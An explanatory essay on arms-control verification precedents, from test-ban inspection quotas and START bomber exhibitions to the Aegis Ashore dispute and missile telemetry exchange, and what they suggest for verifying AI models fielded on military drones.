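# Arms-control precedents for verifying AI models and other dual-use software

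## What verification is, and why AI models are hard to inspect

In arms control, verification means judging from collected evidence whether a party is keeping an agreement. Specialists call the collection of evidence monitoring. A satellite can monitor a missile base, but a government has to decide whether the photographs show a treaty violation. The United States and the Soviet Union began putting verification provisions into agreements in the late 1950s, and over the following decades states extended verification from nuclear tests to missiles, chemical plants and nuclear material. Much of what they check is dual-use, meaning it has permitted (usually civil) uses as well as forbidden or military ones.

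Researchers now ask whether states could check agreements on artificial intelligence in a similar way. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, used nuclear arms control as a case study, focusing mainly on AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips. According to a contribution to AMC Insights (2026), a series from Uppsala University, the inspection regimes of past treaties will not be enough for AI, although their history can guide the design of new ones. Much of the difficulty arises because an AI model is a computer file.

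### The parts of a verification system

*Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 report by the US Congressional Research Service, divides verification into treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution.

A treaty defines the items it limits, so a government knows what to look for. It can also include rules that make checking easier, such as requiring all limited missiles to be kept at named bases. The 2002 Moscow Treaty limited the United States and Russia to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each on the last day of 2012, but the two countries never agreed which warheads counted. Each announced its own number, so neither could confirm the other's.

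Monitoring relies first on national technical means, which are the satellites, radars and listening equipment a state uses to watch another state from outside its territory. The phrase entered US-Soviet treaties in 1972, but the treaties of that decade never defined it, according to *Technology and politics*, a 1985 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. This was partly deliberate, because the treaties forbade interference with national technical means and American officials feared that a published list would leave unlisted systems unprotected. From the 1980s, the two countries added data exchanges, notices of missile movements and on-site inspections.

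In a data exchange, each party declares what it holds and where. Inspectors have to establish that a declaration is correct (what it states is true) and complete (it leaves nothing out). Counting the missiles at a declared base tests correctness. Completeness is harder to establish, since undeclared missiles could be anywhere. Before the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) took effect, the United States did not know how many mobile missiles the Soviet Union had built, and worried that some would stay hidden. Fifteen years of counting eased that worry. The Congressional Research Service noted that the passage of time also eased it, because any missile hidden before START would by then have been ageing, probably without proper maintenance.

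Analysts compare the material from these sources, and some of it usually remains unclear. Evaluation then falls to political leaders, who must decide whether an ambiguous activity is a violation and whether it matters. If they think it is a violation, resolution begins, and they can raise the matter privately, change their own forces in reply or leave the treaty. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had a joint commission for such disputes, but each side accused the other of violations that the commission could not settle, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) draws the lesson that states should use these channels early and quietly, since a public accusation tends to become a fixed position.

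### How much doubt is tolerable

No treaty is completely verifiable. During the arms talks of the 1970s, the United States called a treaty "adequately" verifiable if it had high confidence that it could detect a militarily significant violation in time to offset the danger. A violation is militarily significant if it could undermine the other party's security. In an arsenal of thousands, a few extra missiles would probably not be militarily significant, but several hundred might be.

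Officials in the Reagan administration thought this too lax. They believed that the Soviet Union would break rules even where it gained nothing militarily, and that the United States would suffer politically if it seemed to tolerate this. Their standard of "effective" verification therefore also covered lesser violations that might need a political response. In practice the two standards were much alike. When the negotiator Paul Nitze defended the INF Treaty in 1988, he expressed "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not field a militarily meaningful force for long without Washington seeing some sign of it.

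Both standards leave much to judgment. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), also makes timely detection of a militarily significant violation the key test, but adds that significance depends on whether the parties are enemies or allies. It also argues that quite weak verification can deter violations, because a cheat cannot know what the other side will notice. The amount of verification states demand has varied widely between treaties, and *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) sets out to measure that variation with Uppsala's arms-control data. The standard is also open to abuse. SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, from the same 1985 study, cites the Reagan administration's argument that nobody could verify a ban on anti-satellite weapons, and an analysis that found many of the officials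 making this argument opposed any such ban.

In the nuclear test ban talks of 1962 and 1963, negotiators expressed this judgment as a number of inspections. Seismographs of the time could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and Goodby, who worked on the talks, recalls in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63* that a small explosion in a large cavern might not register at all. The proposed remedy was a yearly quota of on-site inspections at suspicious events. The United States at first insisted on twelve to twenty. Kennedy (1963) explained in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that by December 1962 the US negotiator was mentioning eight to ten. The following April, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that the West was asking for seven and the Soviet Union was offering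 three. Their letter, preserved in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), attributed the gap to "two different lines of reasoning".

Khrushchev maintained that inspection was unnecessary in general and that he had conceded two or three visits only to get an agreement. He often said more than three would be tantamount to spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

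The American position started from estimates recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963). The memo is an account by John McCone, the director of the CIA, of a conversation that February with William Foster, who ran the US arms control agency. Foster expected 40 or 50 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union and thought that intelligence might explain as many as half. On those figures, seven inspections would have covered roughly a third of the remaining events, and three would have covered about one in seven or eight. Either quota would have relied on the risk of an inspection to deter cheating, since neither came near to covering every event. Foster believed that the Soviet Union could probably hide one small test or a few, but not a meaningful series, and he would have accepted six inspections when official policy was still ten. McCone heard the same estimates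 but concluded that the treaty would stop American weapons from improving without guaranteeing that Soviet work would stop too.

So two senior officials of the same government disagreed about the bargain without disputing the seismology. This fits the interpretation in *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) that three and seven each reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, rather than a technical finding. Domestic politics also mattered. According to Goodby, Kennedy believed the Senate would never approve two or three inspections after the United States had so recently asked for twenty.

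Besides the quota, the two sides had not agreed how inspectors would work. At talks in New York in January 1963, the Western delegations tried to get better inspections by accepting fewer of them, but the Soviet delegates would discuss only the number. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that on 15 July Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. Ten days later the three governments initialled a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where states could monitor them from a distance, but left underground testing legal.

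### Civil programmes and rival arsenals

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of nuclear verification that writers on AI often treat as one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that civil nuclear programmes inside a state stay civil, and mainly tries to detect in good time if anyone diverts enough material to matter for a weapon. Arms control verification takes place between states that have agreed to limit their own weapons, and it has no standard form. It ranges from intrusive inspections, as under the INF Treaty, to remote monitoring, as with the network of sensors that detects nuclear tests.

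The distinction matters for AI because the two tasks involve different bargains. An agency that checks whether a commercial data centre is training a forbidden model resembles the IAEA. A state that wants to examine a rival's fielded weapon is in the position of the missile negotiators, since the host has good reason to keep military secrets and will want equal access in return. Panda and McKeon argue that politics has obstructed verification more than technology has in both fields, and they expect the same of AI.

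Political conditions are currently poor. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty underpins most IAEA inspections, and its review conference ended that May without a consensus document, according to Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

### What an AI model is

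The AI models discussed here are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. In training, computers adjust the weights over many examples until the model's outputs are good enough, and the developer saves the result as a file. To run the model, a computer loads the file, takes an input such as a camera image and calculates an output. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, changes what the model can or will do and usually takes far less computing than the original training.

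Three properties of such files cause trouble for inspectors.

If someone removes plutonium from a store, an inspector can find the loss by carefully weighing what is left. Copying a file, however, produces an exact duplicate and leaves the original unchanged, so an inspector can count every declared copy, find them all in place and learn nothing about how many others exist.

**An update can change a model's capabilities without changing its appearance.** Fine-tuning can change the values of the weights without changing how many there are, so the new file may have the same size and format as the old one and run on the same chip in the same casing. Comparing the two files would show that numbers had changed, but not what the change does.

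**The file fits on an ordinary storage device.** At two bytes per weight, a model with seven billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. A model with a trillion weights would take up two terabytes, the capacity of a common office drive. Storage requires no special building, and a stored file gives off nothing that a satellite could detect.

Training a large model is much harder to hide because, as Daley points out, data centres and their power supplies are visible. But seeing a building does not show what its computers are doing. The online essay *If you can't trust then verify* describes the problem as letting each side use its racks of computers for some purposes but not others. A small recognition model may not need a large data centre at all.

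### A drone and its declared model

Suppose a state fields a drone carrying a target-recognition model. It declares that the model is narrow, meaning that it only picks out certain kinds of military vehicle in camera images. Under some future agreement, a rival state wants to confirm this, and also that the drone's operator is not using a general-purpose model alongside it that could interpret orders or plan an attack as well as recognise a vehicle.

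The rival would first ask whether the model on the drone is the declared one. This is a question of correctness, and it has two parts. The file on the drone must match the declared file, and the declared file must really be narrow. Even a perfect match would prove very little if the declaration described the model falsely.

Inspectors also have to consider whether the model will stay as declared. An inspection establishes the facts for one day, and the operator may load an update the next morning. Missiles change too, but a new missile requires flight tests and a factory, both of which outsiders can watch.

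The last question is whether there is another, undeclared model. This is the problem of completeness, which arms control already faced with hidden mobile missiles, and it is worse for software. A hidden missile decays without maintenance, whereas a stored file stays intact, even if newer models overtake it. Foster could tolerate a few concealed nuclear tests because a useful weapons programme needed a series of them. But concealed software may be a single file, which the owner can copy to a whole fleet once a crisis begins, so there could be very little time to respond.

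How short is open to dispute. Perry World House argues that how fast armed forces can absorb AI matters more than how fast AI changes, and that they absorb it slowly. On that view, a hidden model is worth little until crews have trained with it and commanders trust it, and these preparations give a rival more to notice. The argument seems strongest for a model that changes how a unit fights, and weaker for one added to an existing drone without changing the crew's work.

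The parties to any inspection would first have to agree on what the owner shows. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* lists weights, code, training data and logs as the candidates. Each of these could help an enemy defeat a weapon in service, which is the transparency-security trade-off. A drone's owner would probably prefer to show inspectors the outside of the aircraft instead.

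## Telling permitted from forbidden systems when only the software differs

American and Soviet arms control negotiators often had to distinguish a treaty-limited weapon from a permitted aircraft with the same airframe. They did so by agreeing on an observable difference, an external feature visible to an inspector or a satellite that one version has and the other lacks. This method works well when the feature matters to the weapon's function, but much less well when the two versions differ mainly in their software.

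### Bombers and tankers

SALT II, the US-Soviet *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), set a ceiling of 2,400 on long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers together. Some aircraft with a bomber's airframe did other work, and the treaty exempted them only if they had "functionally related observable differences". It defined these as observable features that indicate whether an aircraft can perform a heavy bomber's mission, and the other side had to be able to verify them by national technical means. The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev bombers as tankers, for example, and promised to give them such differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force. New paint would not have been enough, since a repainted bomber can still drop bombs. (The treaty never took effect.)

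For heavy bombers that the ceiling already covered, SALT II accepted a weaker test. Those that carried long-range cruise missiles only had to look different from those that did not. The US Air Force marked its cruise-missile B-52s by adding rounded fairings to the wing roots, which played no part in launching the missiles. It could have removed the fairings, although altering a whole fleet would have taken time and satellites might have detected the change. To distinguish unarmed drones from cruise missiles, the treaty again relied on external design features, backed by a promise not to convert one into the other.

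Under the 1991 START treaty, inspectors could see the aircraft up close. The U.S. State Department's *Definitions Annex* sorts heavy bombers by the weapons they are equipped for or by their purpose. It has separate categories for bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles, bombers equipped for other nuclear weapons, non-nuclear bombers, test bombers and training bombers.

Each side then had to show the other how to tell its bomber categories apart. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Annex 4 to the Inspection Protocol* describes this procedure, called a distinguishability exhibition. The host parked one bomber of each category and variant close together, with one cruise missile of each type nearby. An escort pointed out the differences in photographs and drawings. The inspectors looked for the listed features on the aircraft, measured them at places the escort chose, and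 compared the measurements with figures the two countries had already exchanged. The host could cover everything else, and inspectors had no right to examine unrelated parts of the interior.

At ordinary air bases, many checks depended on size. If a bomber on alert had a weapons bay large enough for a long-range nuclear cruise missile, the host had to open the bay doors and let inspectors look in from outside. In the weapons stores of bases without such missiles, inspectors could choose up to three items for closer examination, but a container qualified only if it could hold the smallest such missile. These thresholds were functionally related to the missile in the strictest sense, because a missile cannot fit into a space shorter than itself. They also let the host keep much of its equipment hidden. If the inspectors still could not identify an object, they recorded this in their report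 and could ask for a photograph, and any dispute was left to their governments.

The 2010 New START treaty also used exhibitions, which allowed Russian experts to confirm that American B-1 bombers had become purely conventional (Pifer, 2018, *Russia Denies it Violates the INF Treaty. OK, Show It*).

### Rules about purpose

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by purpose rather than by features. Under its general purpose criterion, every toxic chemical, and every precursor used to make one, counts as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine and protection against chemical attack. Phosgene shows one reason the drafters wanted this rule. Armies used it as a weapon in the First World War, but factories now use it to make plastics, so a ban would close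 those factories. Another reason is that a fixed list of weapons chemicals would miss any poison invented later.

The drawback of defining a weapon by its purpose is that inspectors cannot see intentions. Quantities help, since no medical use requires a tonne of nerve agent, and the Chemical Weapons Convention also lists chemicals that members must declare. States have generally wanted something physical to check alongside a purpose. START defined training bombers by their purpose, but inspectors could still confirm that each one had undergone the required conversion. Lists of dual-use nuclear equipment also identify items by their technical features.

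An agreement on military AI could borrow the Convention's approach and permit a model only for recognising vehicles. This rule would still apply if engineers changed how they build models. But quantities would not help reveal a violation, because a single copy of a general-purpose model would be enough to commit one.

### The Aegis Ashore dispute

Russia and the United States disagreed for years over a difference that lay partly in software. The INF Treaty banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres but did not cover sea-launched missiles. American warships carry the Mk-41, a vertical launcher that can fire both defensive interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles. Aegis Ashore, an American missile defence system, put Mk-41 launchers on land in Romania and Poland. Each site would have a radar, a command centre and 24 SM-3 interceptors, according to the Atlantic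 Council's *Top Pentagon Official Disputes Russian Claims that Aegis Ashore Violates INF Treaty* (2015).

Russia's Foreign Ministry complained publicly in 2014 that these launchers could fire intermediate-range cruise missiles, which on land would violate the treaty. In Arms Control Wonk's *Russia Claims U.S. INF Violations* (2014), the former Senate committee staff member Thomas Moore dismissed the complaint as a reaction to an American accusation, but acknowledged that Moscow had raised similar issues before. Washington had just charged Russia with testing a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729, and the State Department repeated the charge every year until 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The Arms Control Association reported at the time of Russia's complaint that it was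 unclear whether the land-based launcher would keep its ability to fire cruise missiles.

Brian McKeon, then a senior Pentagon official, gave the American answer in June 2015. He conceded that Aegis Ashore might look a lot like the system on a cruiser, but said it lacked the software, fire-control hardware and support equipment needed to launch a land-attack missile. The State Department gave much the same list in December 2017.

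The treaty itself used a simpler test, under which all launchers of a type fell under the treaty if anyone had tested one for firing a ground-launched missile. The Federation of American Scientists' *Sunday's US Missile Launch, Explained* (2019) concludes that the Mk-41 was legal because nobody had fired a banned missile from one on land while the treaty was in force. SALT II had a similar rule for the launchers of intercontinental missiles. Such rules suit satellite monitoring, which can detect a flight test but not an unused capability. They give much less warning when the missile and launcher have already worked together at sea. Moore, while defending the American position, acknowledged that software changes can modify the launcher on a ship.

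In *Russia May Have Violated the INF Treaty*, Postol (2019), an emeritus professor at MIT, rejected the argument from missing software altogether, comparing it to claiming that a workstation computer cannot read flash drives. Postol was describing what the sites could become and American officials were describing what they were, so both could have been right.

The INF Treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later, the United States fired a Tomahawk more than 500 kilometres from a Mk-41 launcher on San Nicolas Island, California. The Federation of American Scientists said that the Pentagon seemed to have just bolted the launcher to a semi-trailer, and that combining an existing missile and launcher was not difficult engineering. A Pentagon spokesperson told Willett (*US tests ground-launched missile concept previously banned under INF*) that the system tested was not the same as Aegis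 Ashore, and that Aegis Ashore could not fire a Tomahawk.

The test proved that the cells could launch a Tomahawk from land when connected to the right equipment, but it did not show what equipment was installed in Romania. If the treaty had still applied, the two countries would have had to decide whether a "type" of launcher meant the cells alone or the cells with their electronics and software. Under the narrower meaning, a single test in California would have made the Romanian site a violation.

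Pifer suggested letting Russian experts visit the sites and open some of the launchers, periodically if necessary. They would have seen which missiles were in those cells that day. The size thresholds that worked for bombers would not have helped, because a cell that holds an SM-3 also has room for the slightly shorter Tomahawk. Inspectors could also have looked for the missing fire-control hardware. Its absence would have been a functionally related difference that lasted until someone delivered and installed the equipment. To check the software, they would have had to examine the code that controls the interceptors, which the United States had strong reasons to keep secret. The operators could also have changed that code after the visit without the trucks and cranes needed to bring in missiles, which a satellite might notice.

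Pifer's matching proposal for the 9M729 shows how much easier a physical question can be to settle. Russia could have shown the missile to American experts, who would have examined features such as the size of its fuel tanks, which limits how far it can fly.

In 2021 the Carnegie Endowment's *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* proposed a confidence-building regime for the Aegis Ashore sites, and noted that the INF Treaty had already allowed Soviet and Russian inspections at bases in five NATO countries. In January 2022 the United States offered Russia a way to confirm that no Tomahawks were in Romania and Poland, in return for similar access to two Russian missile bases that the United States would choose. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and neither visit took place. The offer concerned missiles, which inspectors could see, and would not have settled the argument about software.

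Better access might not have ended the dispute. The Federation of American Scientists suspected that no amount of transparency would have satisfied Vladimir Putin, who seemed to object mainly to there being missile defences in Europe at all. RFE/RL reported that when Russia pressed its demand about the launchers in February 2019, the Romanian minister Teodor Melescanu called it an excuse for Russia's own missile programmes.

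### When dual-use technology defeats agreements

Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) offers a general theory of why some technologies are so hard to limit. It rates 24 military technologies on two properties.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civil use. It is high when the military and civil versions look different, come from different production lines, appear in different places, and take a long time to convert from one to the other. When it is low, violations are hard to detect, so states need better intelligence or closer inspection.

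Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civil economy use a technology. High integration makes inspection dangerous to the host, because inspectors see more than they need to check compliance. An inspector who visits a civil drone factory to check that it makes no armed drones also learns how the country could produce military drones in wartime.

The two properties give four combinations.

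| | Military and civil uses are easy to tell apart | Military and civil uses are hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Best prospects for agreement (long-range ballistic missiles) | Agreement possible with intrusive inspection (nuclear technology) |
| **Many uses** | Agreement possible with limited inspection or none (warships, aircraft) | "Dead zone" in which most agreements fail (anti-satellite and cyber weapons) |

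Warships have heavy guns and armour that merchant ships lack, and the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspections. Civilian and military uses of nuclear plants are harder to tell apart, because the equipment that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb. An American official observed in 1967 that outsiders could often locate a nuclear facility but usually could not tell what went on inside without inspection. States still accepted inspectors, which Vaynman and Volpe attribute to nuclear technology being isolated from other technology. West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their reactors, but not that the inspections would compromise their other defences.

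By the late 1970s, space technology was hard to limit by treaty because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and because both armed forces and businesses had come to depend on satellites. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans replied that they would not use it as a weapon, but struggled to find a way for the Soviet Union to verify this. The talks failed, although the same two governments signed SALT II in 1979.

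Vaynman and Volpe made the ratings themselves from case studies, and some of the evidence has more than one explanation. The Reagan administration called an anti-satellite ban unverifiable, but it was also developing and testing an anti-satellite missile, which gave it another reason to refuse. The failures of the 1980s are therefore a poor test of the theory. The talks under President Carter are better evidence, because his administration sought a verifiable ban and still ran into the problem of the Shuttle.

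Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone and call the obstacles "insurmountable". They expect military AI to look like civil AI from outside, with any sign of its use hidden in the code. They also expect states to refuse access to the code, because AI will be part of so many other weapons and products. They suggest that states agree on rules for behaviour instead, since others can observe what a state does with a technology more easily than what it owns. They acknowledge that, under such an agreement, nobody could respond to a violation until the damage was done.

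The whole verdict may not apply to the drone. Its declared model and the feared one are both military, so they differ in whether they are narrow or general. Distinguishability is still very low, because both models can run on the same computer and switching between them takes only as long as loading a file. Integration varies by case. AI in general is used widely, but a model trained for one aircraft may have a single use, which would put it nearer to nuclear technology, where states have accepted intrusive inspection. If the owner trained the model on images that also guide its missiles, it belongs in the dead zone. The owner may not want to tell a rival which case applies.

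### Whether looking at the drone could settle the matter

The pessimistic argument about the drone is that an inspector cannot tell by looking at it which model it contains. To confirm by inspection that a system is permitted, the inspector needs to observe a function-related difference between it and a forbidden one. A narrow model and a general model on the same computer show no such difference.

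Inspectors need a difference between permitted and forbidden systems so that they know what to look for. Cosmetic differences are less useful because an owner can fake them. States can avoid the need for a difference, however, by counting everything of a type as if it were armed, as the INF Treaty did with tested launchers. An AI agreement could similarly treat every drone computer able to run a general model as though it were running one. This would be simple to verify, but it would also restrict the narrow systems that the parties wanted to keep.

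The two models show no difference in casing, wiring or chips, because loading another file does not change the hardware. They may differ when the computer is running, since its power use and radio emissions depend on the program. The conclusion therefore applies only to visual inspection and does not rule out telling the models apart by reading the file, testing the model or taking measurements while it runs.

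A more direct objection is that the hardware may differ too. General models are usually much larger than narrow ones, so they need more memory and faster chips, and an inspector can examine both. A small enough computer couldn't run a general model, just as a weapons bay that is too short can't hold a cruise missile.

Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, made an early proposal of this kind. Inspectors would open a military system and look for AI chips, processors designed for the many parallel multiplications that AI models require. If the part that releases weapons had no such chip, and no connection to a part that did, AI would probably not control it. Mittelsteadt called this a blunt method, best used to decide which systems need a closer look. It relied on a forecast that specialised chips would soon dominate AI systems, and Mittelsteadt accepted that ordinary processors might be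 enough for small drones. A more basic problem with using the method on the declared drone is that it detects only whether a system uses AI. The owner has already said that the drone contains an AI model, so inspectors would learn nothing new by finding an AI chip.

Memory is a better candidate, but some small computers have enough for both a specialized model and a general one. A vehicle-recognition model might have 50 million weights, which take up 100 megabytes at two bytes each. Engineers can compress a general language model with seven billion weights from 14 gigabytes to about 3.5 by storing each weight in half a byte instead of two, with some loss of quality. Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano Super, a small computer board that went on sale for robots and drones in late 2024, has eight gigabytes of memory, so it could hold the recognition model and the compressed general model together with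 more than half its memory free.

Speed would not rule this out either. Such a model has to read nearly all of its weights from memory to produce each fragment of a word. The board can read about 102 gigabytes a second, which allows at most 29 fragments a second, faster than most people read. The board was small even when new. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, released for robots in August 2025, has 128 gigabytes of memory, enough for a compressed model of around 200 billion weights.

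The size of a board's memory limits the size of the model it can run. A model with a trillion weights would need some 500 gigabytes even at half a byte per weight, which is more than either board can hold, so an inspector who confirmed the size of the memory could rule out the largest models. But small general models would still fit, as would the much smaller narrow one, and the limit becomes less useful as developers make small models more capable.

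States could instead create the difference they need, as the Soviet Union promised to do with its tankers. The owner could build the drone with, say, 512 megabytes of memory, which is ample for the declared model but too little for the seven-billion-weight one. This would be a functionally related observable difference in the SALT II sense, except that inspectors would need to open the casing to see it. The owner could not install better recognition models later or use cheap commercial boards with spare capacity. The limit would also be of little use if the drone had a fast radio link to a larger computer, or if its operator kept a general model on a laptop.

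Mittelsteadt's other proposals would leave much of the system closed. In a drone, inspectors would examine only the subsystems that carry out restricted functions, such as releasing a weapon. These would be open "verification zones". Everything else would be a "quarantine zone", which inspectors would assume contains AI. They would then trace where the weapon's commands come from. A physical gap or a short, readable piece of checking software could stop the closed zones from sending an order to fire. This eases the disclosure problem because the owner could keep its most secret technology out of the open zones. Inspectors would check what the model can control rather than what kind of model it is. A general model hidden in the drone could still plan an attack, but it could not fire without a human command. Mittelsteadt expected that many existing systems would need substantial redesign to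 be divided this way.

To detect changes made after the inspection, Mittelsteadt proposed keeping a hash of the approved software, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. Another idea was a sensor on the drone that learns its computer's normal radio emissions and reports unfamiliar patterns. Research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had used nearly the same technique to detect malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time. Detection would be harder on a drone in service, because emissions drift as chips age and nearby power lines or radar jammers could set off false alarms.

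## Sharing test data: missile telemetry under the START treaties

An inspector cannot tell how many warheads a missile could carry by looking at it in its silo, just as an inspector cannot tell which AI model a drone is running by looking at the drone. The United States and the Soviet Union answered such questions largely from flight tests. During a test, a missile broadcasts telemetry, measurements such as acceleration, pressure and temperature, which its engineers need because they will probably never get the missile back. Under the 1991 START treaty, the two countries gave each other recordings of these broadcasts after each test of a long-range missile. This is the closest arms-control precedent for a state handing over the results of tests on an AI model.

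### Reading a test flight

Long before the two sides exchanged telemetry, each intercepted the other's. *Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War* (Bernard, 2016), a history published by the US National Security Agency, describes how the United States collected Soviet telemetry with ground stations, ships, aircraft and satellites. One system stood on Shemya Island in Alaska, within range of the Kamchatka peninsula, where Soviet test missiles came down. The Soviet Union was so large that it was sometimes hard to establish when and where a test would happen, and in 1964 the Pentagon set up a centre to alert all its collectors.

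In *Telemetry Analysis*, a formerly secret CIA article from the 1960s, Brandwein explained how analysts interpreted the signals. Listening stations usually received a signal only while the missile was above their horizon, and the analysts had no key showing which channel carried which measurement, or in what units. So they started from the measurements that any rocket engineer would want and tested their guesses against physics. For example, when a liquid-fuelled engine shuts down, the pressure in its fuel system falls to zero in well under a second, while the turbine that drives the pumps takes four to eight seconds to stop. An analyst with a recording of the shutdown could therefore tell the two traces apart.

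Acceleration was the most useful measurement. A rocket stage that burns propellant at a steady rate pushes with constant force on a vehicle that keeps getting lighter, so the acceleration rises along a curve of known shape:

a = K₂ / (K₁ − t)

Here t is the time since the stage ignited and a is the acceleration, in multiples of Earth's gravity. K₁ is the starting weight of the stage and everything above it, divided by the weight of propellant burned each second. K₂ is the thrust divided by the same burn rate.

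The calculated acceleration becomes infinite when t reaches K₁, the moment when the missile would have burned all its mass, including its tanks and payload. No missile gets that far, but an analyst can find K₁ by extending the acceleration curve. In Brandwein's example, the second stage ignited 105 seconds after launch and shut down at 250 seconds, and the extended curve reached infinity at 308 seconds. The stage had burned for 145 seconds and, at the same rate, would have needed another 58 seconds to burn the remaining mass. The remaining mass was therefore 58/145, or 0.4, times the mass of the propellant already burned.

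That remainder includes the empty stage as well as the payload, so it puts an upper limit on the payload. If the propellant weighed ten tonnes, the remainder would weigh four, and an empty stage of one tonne would leave three for the payload. Analysts needed other clues to convert the ratios to actual weights. Fuel sloshing in a tank produces a slow ripple in the telemetry, and the ripple's frequency helps analysts estimate the tank's diameter. Very occasionally, a station picked up the signal of a missile still on the launch pad, where its accelerometer had to read exactly one g, and analysts could use that reading to set the scale for the rest of the flight.

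Brandwein warned that one wrong identification would cause errors in everything that followed. But according to CIA's *The Case of SS6*, American analysts made several mistakes about the first Soviet intercontinental missile and still calculated the weight of its payload correctly.

Arms negotiators were interested in throw-weight, the weight a missile can send towards its targets, including warheads, decoys and the mechanism that releases them. On a missile with several warheads, this mechanism has its own small engines. After the main stages have burned out, it adjusts its course and releases a warhead, then does the same for the next. Analysts can count these manoeuvres in the acceleration data. Engineers sometimes rehearse a release without letting anything go, and analysts counted those rehearsals too. The count shows how many warheads the missile has been tested to deliver, while the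 throw-weight limits how many warheads of a given weight it could deliver.

### From SALT II to START

The first US-Soviet agreement on long-range missiles, in 1972, banned deliberate concealment that would impede verification but did not mention telemetry. SALT II, in a clause that Bernard quotes, allowed each side to transmit its telemetry however it liked, including in encrypted form, but banned deliberately denying the other side telemetry when this impeded verification. The treaty did not list the measurements that verification required, so, as the Congressional Research Service points out, the country conducting the test decided what it could encrypt.

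In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that Soviet encryption had violated this rule. The Soviet side maintained that it was not hiding anything relevant to the treaty and asked which measurements the Americans lacked. The Americans did not want to specify them, because a list would have indicated which signals their stations could receive and read. A ban on hiding "whatever verification needs" thus meant that the monitoring side had to reveal its own abilities in order to complain.

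START replaced the vague ban with duties. A country had to take measurements on board during every flight test of a long-range missile and broadcast all of them. With narrow exceptions, it could not encrypt or jam the signal, send it in a narrow beam, or store the data in a capsule instead of broadcasting it. It also had to hand over a package of material, at first within 50 days of the test and later within 65. The *Protocol on Telemetric Information* sets out the contents:

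- tapes of all the telemetry broadcast during the flight, with a summary explaining any gaps;
- "interpretive data", which described how the signal was laid out and identified the measurements needed to work out the acceleration of the stages, the times at which they separated and the times of warhead releases;
- an acceleration profile of the whole powered flight, precise to a tenth of a metre per second squared, with at least five readings a second.

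The package removed both of Brandwein's handicaps. The tapes covered parts of the flight that listening stations had missed, and the interpretive data showed how to read them. The testing country had to explain the layout of nearly the whole signal, but it only had to name the measurements that bore on throw-weight and warhead numbers, so a recipient might have a perfect recording of some other channel and still have to guess what it measured.

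The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information* acknowledges that no rule required a country to take any particular measurement. A country could in principle have tested a missile without an accelerometer, but it would still have had to give the other side an acceleration profile, using its engineers' estimates if necessary.

The two countries used different recording equipment, so each had to demonstrate its equipment and let the other acquire it to play the tapes. After demonstrations in Washington in August 1992 and in Moscow in January 1993, they agreed to deliver and install playback machines on each other's territory, with the supplier paying. A country that received an incomplete or unreadable tape could ask for an explanation or a new copy.

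Under the exceptions, a country could encrypt telemetry in tests of retired missile types and in up to two tests a year of one current type. It could not choose a different current type until it had retired the first. In all these tests, it could encrypt only data about the missile's front section, and only after that section had separated. It could never encrypt data about the stages or the release mechanism, which revealed the missile's throw-weight and number of warheads.

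### How the recipient could trust a tape

A country that supplies its own test data could alter it. The START tapes were credible because the other side had usually recorded some of the same broadcast itself.

Re-entry was the hardest case, because friction with the atmosphere surrounds the warhead with plasma, a cloud of charged particles that blocks radio signals. According to the official analysis, START allowed the tester to record measurements on board during this phase and recover them afterwards. Where possible, the same re-entry vehicle also had to broadcast all the measurements it made before and after the plasma phase and, after the plasma cleared, some of those it had recorded. The other side could compare what it received with the tape that arrived weeks later.

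The same comparison was possible for the rest of the flight, wherever a ship or station had been in range. It covered only part of the tape, but a forger would have had to know which part to avoid detection. The forged section would also have had to be consistent with the rest of the flight, because altering the acceleration in one place changes the speed the missile should have reached, which radar can measure.

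### New START's smaller exchange

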